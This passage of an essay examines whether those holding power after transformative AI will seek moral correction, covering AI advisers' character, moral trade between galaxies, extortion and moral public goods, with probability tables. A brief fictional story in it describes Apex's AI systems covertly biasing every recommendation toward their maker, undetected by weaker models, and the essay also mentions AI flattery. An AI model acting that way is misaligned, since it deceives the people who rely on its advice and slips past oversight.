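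Much would then depend on the adviser's character, which a few people inside AI companies now decide. MacAskill describes a range of possible systems, from an AI that does whatever its user wants, including harm, to one with its own goals that helps its user only when doing so serves those goals. He favours something in between, an AI that has some concern for others and helps people reflect but does not promote a particular moral theory. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, objected that many people find it creepy when an AI tries to improve them, and that an AI with no vision of the good may be safer because it has less reason to seek power. MacAskill thought the safety objection important and said that only evidence could settle it.

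Flattery is a more immediate problem. MacAskill worries that even after companies remove the worst of it, AI systems might subtly reinforce a user's political and ethical opinions. A ruler who controls the developer could also order an AI that obeys without question. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours includes a fictional story in which a nine-member council runs America's AI programme with advice from systems built by one company, Apex. The systems quietly favour Apex in every risk assessment and recommendation, and weaker AI models cannot detect the bias. Advice in the story is easy to get and everyone follows it, which makes the bias more harmful.

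Advice takes time to absorb, even when it is easy to get. Elon Musk, whose companies build AI, spends about an hour a week on his $16 billion foundation, according to a Fortune headline from November 2026. An AI could sort the grants for him, but an hour a week probably leaves him little room to change his mind about what his money is for.

### What abundance could change

The most appealing argument for optimism is that people can give away a larger share of their income as they get richer, without any change in character. Suppose a woman gets less satisfaction from each extra dollar she spends on herself, but the same satisfaction from each dollar she gives away, and the two are equal once she spends $10 million a year on herself. On an income of $5 million she gives nothing, on $20 million she gives half, and on $1 billion she gives 99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the people who make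 the big decisions after transformative AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today, so even those with only a faint wish to do good could devote nearly all their wealth to it.

The Anthropic founders' pledge fits this pattern, but billionaires' giving in general does not. Billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes could earn, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that within rich countries the wealthy may even give a smaller share than everyone else.

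Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that abundance will probably raise the share of resources spent altruistically. They doubt that the share will approach 100%, because some selfish wants may never run out, and advanced technology would give people with such wants much more to buy. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. Others may want to outdo a rival, who can always build something bigger.

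Even a ruler who had satisfied his selfish wants might spend his remaining wealth on a religion or ideology that he refuses to examine. Abundance can make people generous, but it gives them no new reason to ask whether they are supporting the right causes. George Soros, for example, would probably have funded the same causes if he had been a thousand times richer.

### What the founders' backgrounds could change

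Some of the people now building AI come from circles where people commonly ask for correction. By Pollard's account, Kaplan and Amodei were interested in comparing charities before they had any money, so their interest cannot have been a billionaire's public relations. If such people ended up with power, the chance that a given one would seek correction might be nearer 20% than 2%.

The 20% figure is a guess, and it applies only if power goes to these people. Power could as easily go to another company, or to a government that takes control of all the companies. Bankman-Fried also came from the same circles. People who learned from the same books and friends tend to miss the same things, so seven founders asking one another for criticism may get less of it than seven strangers would.

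### Why the number of holders matters

Suppose each holder of power seeks correction with probability p, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance that at least one of them seeks it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten holders each independently have a 2% chance of seeking correction, the chance that none does is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one does is about 18%. The last column of the table does not assume independence. Instead, nobody seeks correction in nine groups out of ten, and each member of the remaining group does so with probability 20%, which keeps the average across all holders at 2%.

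| Holders of power | Independent, 2% each | Independent, 20% each | Clustered, 2% on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 89% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 10% |

A thousand holders of power would almost certainly include someone who seeks correction if each holder's willingness to seek it were independent of the others'. But if holders cluster, adding more soon stops raising the chance of finding such a person, because they all come from the same kind of group.

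Clustering is the more realistic assumption for small groups. According to Forethought's research on moral diversity, people who seize power together are likely to be close-knit and to share a background, like the employees of one laboratory. If the nine members of Hadshar's fictional council were independent, there would be a 17% chance that at least one was a correction-seeker, but three of the seats belong to Apex. Power-holders could also become alike after they take power. If a thousand of them consult the same AI system, they will probably all share any blind spot it has.

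Sharing power among more people also helps because equals can argue. Forethought thinks most of this benefit comes from going from one ruler to between ten and a hundred, provided they talk to one another and do not surround themselves with human or AI flatterers. Having more people in power also makes it more likely that one of them will go very far in seeking correction. Forethought imagines "superreflectors" who would have their AI systems build the strongest case for every known moral outlook and invent millions of new ones, and guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 people in power would do this. The donors who paid for criticism of their own views on AI did something similar on a tiny scale.

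Adding holders of power does not raise the average share of power held by correction-seekers. If each of ten holders has a 2% chance of being a correction-seeker, the group will include 0.2 correction-seekers on average, which is 2% of the total, the same as for a single ruler. So having more holders improves the future only if the first good holder matters more than the second or third. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could well be so, because the first could trade with the others.

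### Why a minority might be enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most powerful people will converge on the right moral view and act on it. They have more hope for partial convergence, in which only some powerful people do so, perhaps as few as one in a million. Those few could get much of what they want by bargaining with everyone else.

A very rich collector with only a tiny fraction of the world's wealth can buy most of the surviving coins that show Julius Caesar, because their owners would rather have the money. Moral trade works the same way. If most people care little about how digital minds fare, a minority who care a lot could pay them to treat such minds well.

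Suppose most people would be content with a pleasant human civilisation, while a small group wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach, each side would get nearly everything it wanted. If they instead divided every galaxy in proportion to their numbers, the majority would gain distant stars it has no use for, and the minority would lose nearly all of what it values.

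Forethought turned this idea into a simple model in its research on moral diversity. After AI transforms the economy, those in power bid for resources in space. Most are easygoing and want only what is nearby. Two rare types bid for the rest. "Bodhisattvas" want to use it in the best way, and "rivals" want it for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. If B bodhisattvas and R rivals bid, the future achieves a fraction B/(B + R) of its possible value.

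If one holder of power in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the expected value with a single holder is one ten-thousandth that of the best future. With enough holders that both types are likely to be present, the expected value approaches half that of the best future and then stops rising. The last column adds the danger that one holder in 100,000 is able and willing to wreck everything, for example by setting off a disaster in space that destroys whole galaxies.

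| Holders of power | Expected share of the best future | Same, with rare destroyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |

Forethought thinks it unlikely that one person could destroy so much, and puts the best number of power holders between 10,000 and a million. That range assumes that power holders differ as much as randomly chosen people do, and it doesn't account for fairness or the bad character of many who seize power. The author suspects the true figure is higher. The estimates behind the range are very rough. A bodhisattva needs a strong commitment to doing good, a sound way of reflecting and the right moral intuitions to begin with. Multiplying guesses about how common each trait is suggests that anywhere from one person in four to one in a million qualifies.

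Most donors who seek correction would still not reach the right view and act on it. A donor can welcome advice and still have the wrong starting intuitions, or give only part of her fortune to what she thinks best. Suppose 2% of those who hold power after transformative AI seek correction, and one in 20 of those reaches the right view and acts on it. That is one power holder in a thousand. The chance of there being at least one is about 1% among ten independent power holders and 63% among a thousand.

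### The conditions for trade

The galaxy bargain works because the majority is easy to satisfy. If everyone's wants grow in step with resources, nobody has spare galaxies to sell, and both sides can gain only if the same resources can serve both. Someone who cares about bliss and someone who cares about wisdom might together create a society of blissful, wise people. But if each wants the most efficient way of producing their own good, a compromise will probably give neither much more than they could get alone.

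People whose values seem close may have less to trade with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care above all about worship but disagree about which god to worship. Either could strike a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, than with the other.

Today the people who care what happens in faraway galaxies are unusually likely to be altruists. Once people are enormously rich and have superintelligent help in working out what they want, many more types of people may care, so altruists may face more competition for distant resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 were altruistic in the right way, one in 100 of those with limitless wants would be. If fortunes were equal, these altruists would get about 1% of the contested resources, which is ten times their share of the population but far too little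 for a mostly great future.

Trade also requires people to keep their bargains. AI should help by making enforceable contracts possible, and it should also find deals that nobody would have noticed. The rules for collective decisions matter because a majority could vote to ban something it merely finds distasteful, even if a minority values it more than anything else. Timing matters because people who still lack ordinary comforts may sell distant resources cheaply, while people who already have all the comforts they want may care only about getting more galaxies.

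Concentration of power can block trade altogether. If three people control everything and none of them aims at the good, none of them will trade for it, however efficient the bargaining. A correction-seeking donor who holds no power by then could still offer advice, but she would have nothing to trade.

### Threats

The tools that make bargains possible also make extortion possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who cares about them a great deal. Alice can threaten to mistreat a huge number of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for something he considers worthless. Whatever Bob does, he will probably wish Alice had never existed, whereas both sides of an ordinary trade are glad the other exists.

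Extortion is most dangerous to the people an optimist hopes will be powerful. An extortionist has more ways to threaten someone who has learned to care about hens, foreigners and digital minds than to threaten a ruler who cares only about his own palace. The person with wider concerns is also less likely to make threats herself, so she could lose most of her resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

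Threats that people do carry out could be much worse. Suppose the holders of power spend 60% of all resources on good things and 5% on carrying out threats. If the same resources produce 20 times as much suffering as happiness, weighted by moral importance, the threats do 100 units of harm against 60 units of good, so the world is worse than an empty one.

How much threats matter depends on the right moral view. If there is a limit to how good things can get, and good things can fairly easily offset bad ones, trade will probably lead to a mostly great future even with some threats. If bad things weigh much more heavily, a few threats could undo nearly everything that trade achieves. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not studied threats in depth. Little has been published on the subject, partly because researchers fear that discussing extortion will teach people how to do it. Moorhouse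 and MacAskill are also not sure that a legal system able to prevent extortion would be stable or acceptable to everyone, which leaves a large gap in the case for trade.

### Goods that many people want a little

Trade might work even if nobody is very altruistic. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming, but none wants enough to pay for alone. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and a colleague argue that how well the future goes may depend heavily on whether people can pay for such goods together.

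Their main example gives everyone the same preferences. A person's satisfaction is

u = √x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g

Here x is what she spends on basic comforts, y is what she spends on things only she values, such as simulations of herself, and g is what everyone spends in total on something they all value, such as new civilisations full of happy people. She values a dollar of y five billion times as much as a dollar of g.

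In a hypothetical world with $100 trillion, a lone ruler spends $400 on comforts and the rest on himself in other ways, because after the first $400, another dollar of comforts gives him less satisfaction than a dollar of other spending on himself. If the same money is split evenly among ten billion people who cannot cooperate, each also spends $400 on comforts and the remaining $9,600 on themselves in other ways.

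Suppose they now agree that if one pays, all pay. Each dollar a person contributes then brings $10 billion of the shared good, worth 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar of y. She cuts her spending on comforts to $100 and contributes the other $9,900.

| Who decides | Comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
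| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

With these numbers, cooperation becomes worthwhile only when at least five billion people take part. If each person valued private projects only 1,000 times as much as the shared good, 1,000 people would be enough to break even, and a million people would each be a thousand times better off by their own standards. Forethought thinks ratios in the thousands or millions are quite plausible, and ratios in the billions somewhat plausible.

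The hard part is getting everyone to pay, since each person would rather enjoy the shared good while others fund it. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses. If it needs only 90% to sign, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't. Future people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody asks them to contribute. Forethought has found no voluntary scheme that reliably solves this. For now it prefers governments that can tax people and spend the money on what they vote for, which means spreading power widely without splitting the world into millions of independent states.

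The result changes if each person wants one mansion and, after that, cares only about the shared good. A single ruler would buy one mansion and spend the rest on the shared good, while ten billion people would buy ten billion mansions first. If people cannot cooperate, a dictator may therefore fund more of the shared good than a free population would, because one person's selfish wants take fewer resources to satisfy.

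One argument would give even a lone ruler a reason to fund what others value. In a large enough universe, many distant beings may make decisions in much the same way as he does, so his choice is evidence of theirs. If he funds something they all value, he can expect them to do the same, and he cannot free-ride because he should expect them to spend selfishly if he does. Forethought calls this evidential cooperation in large worlds. The argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, in which a person should consider what his choice indicates about others' choices even when he cannot influence them. An AI adviser could quickly explain the argument to a dictator, but he might not act on it.

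If cooperation works, a selfish person and a generous one would both end up paying for the good they share, so how strongly people care about it matters less than what it is. But people could cooperate on something worthless or cruel, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly. They could also cooperate only within a narrower group. Someone who values the glory of her nation 100 times as much as the good of humanity would do better to cooperate with a billion fellow citizens than with ten billion people. Moral correction would then be most useful for changing which goods people share, which is where donors have the least experience of being corrected.

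Forethought also considers people who spend a fixed share of their money on others, however much good their giving would do. Cooperation would not lead such people to give more. Forethought thinks most people behave this way today, since they rarely give a larger share after learning that some charities do enormous good per dollar. The larger donors in Karlan and Wood's experiment are a small exception, because they gave more after reading evidence that a programme worked.
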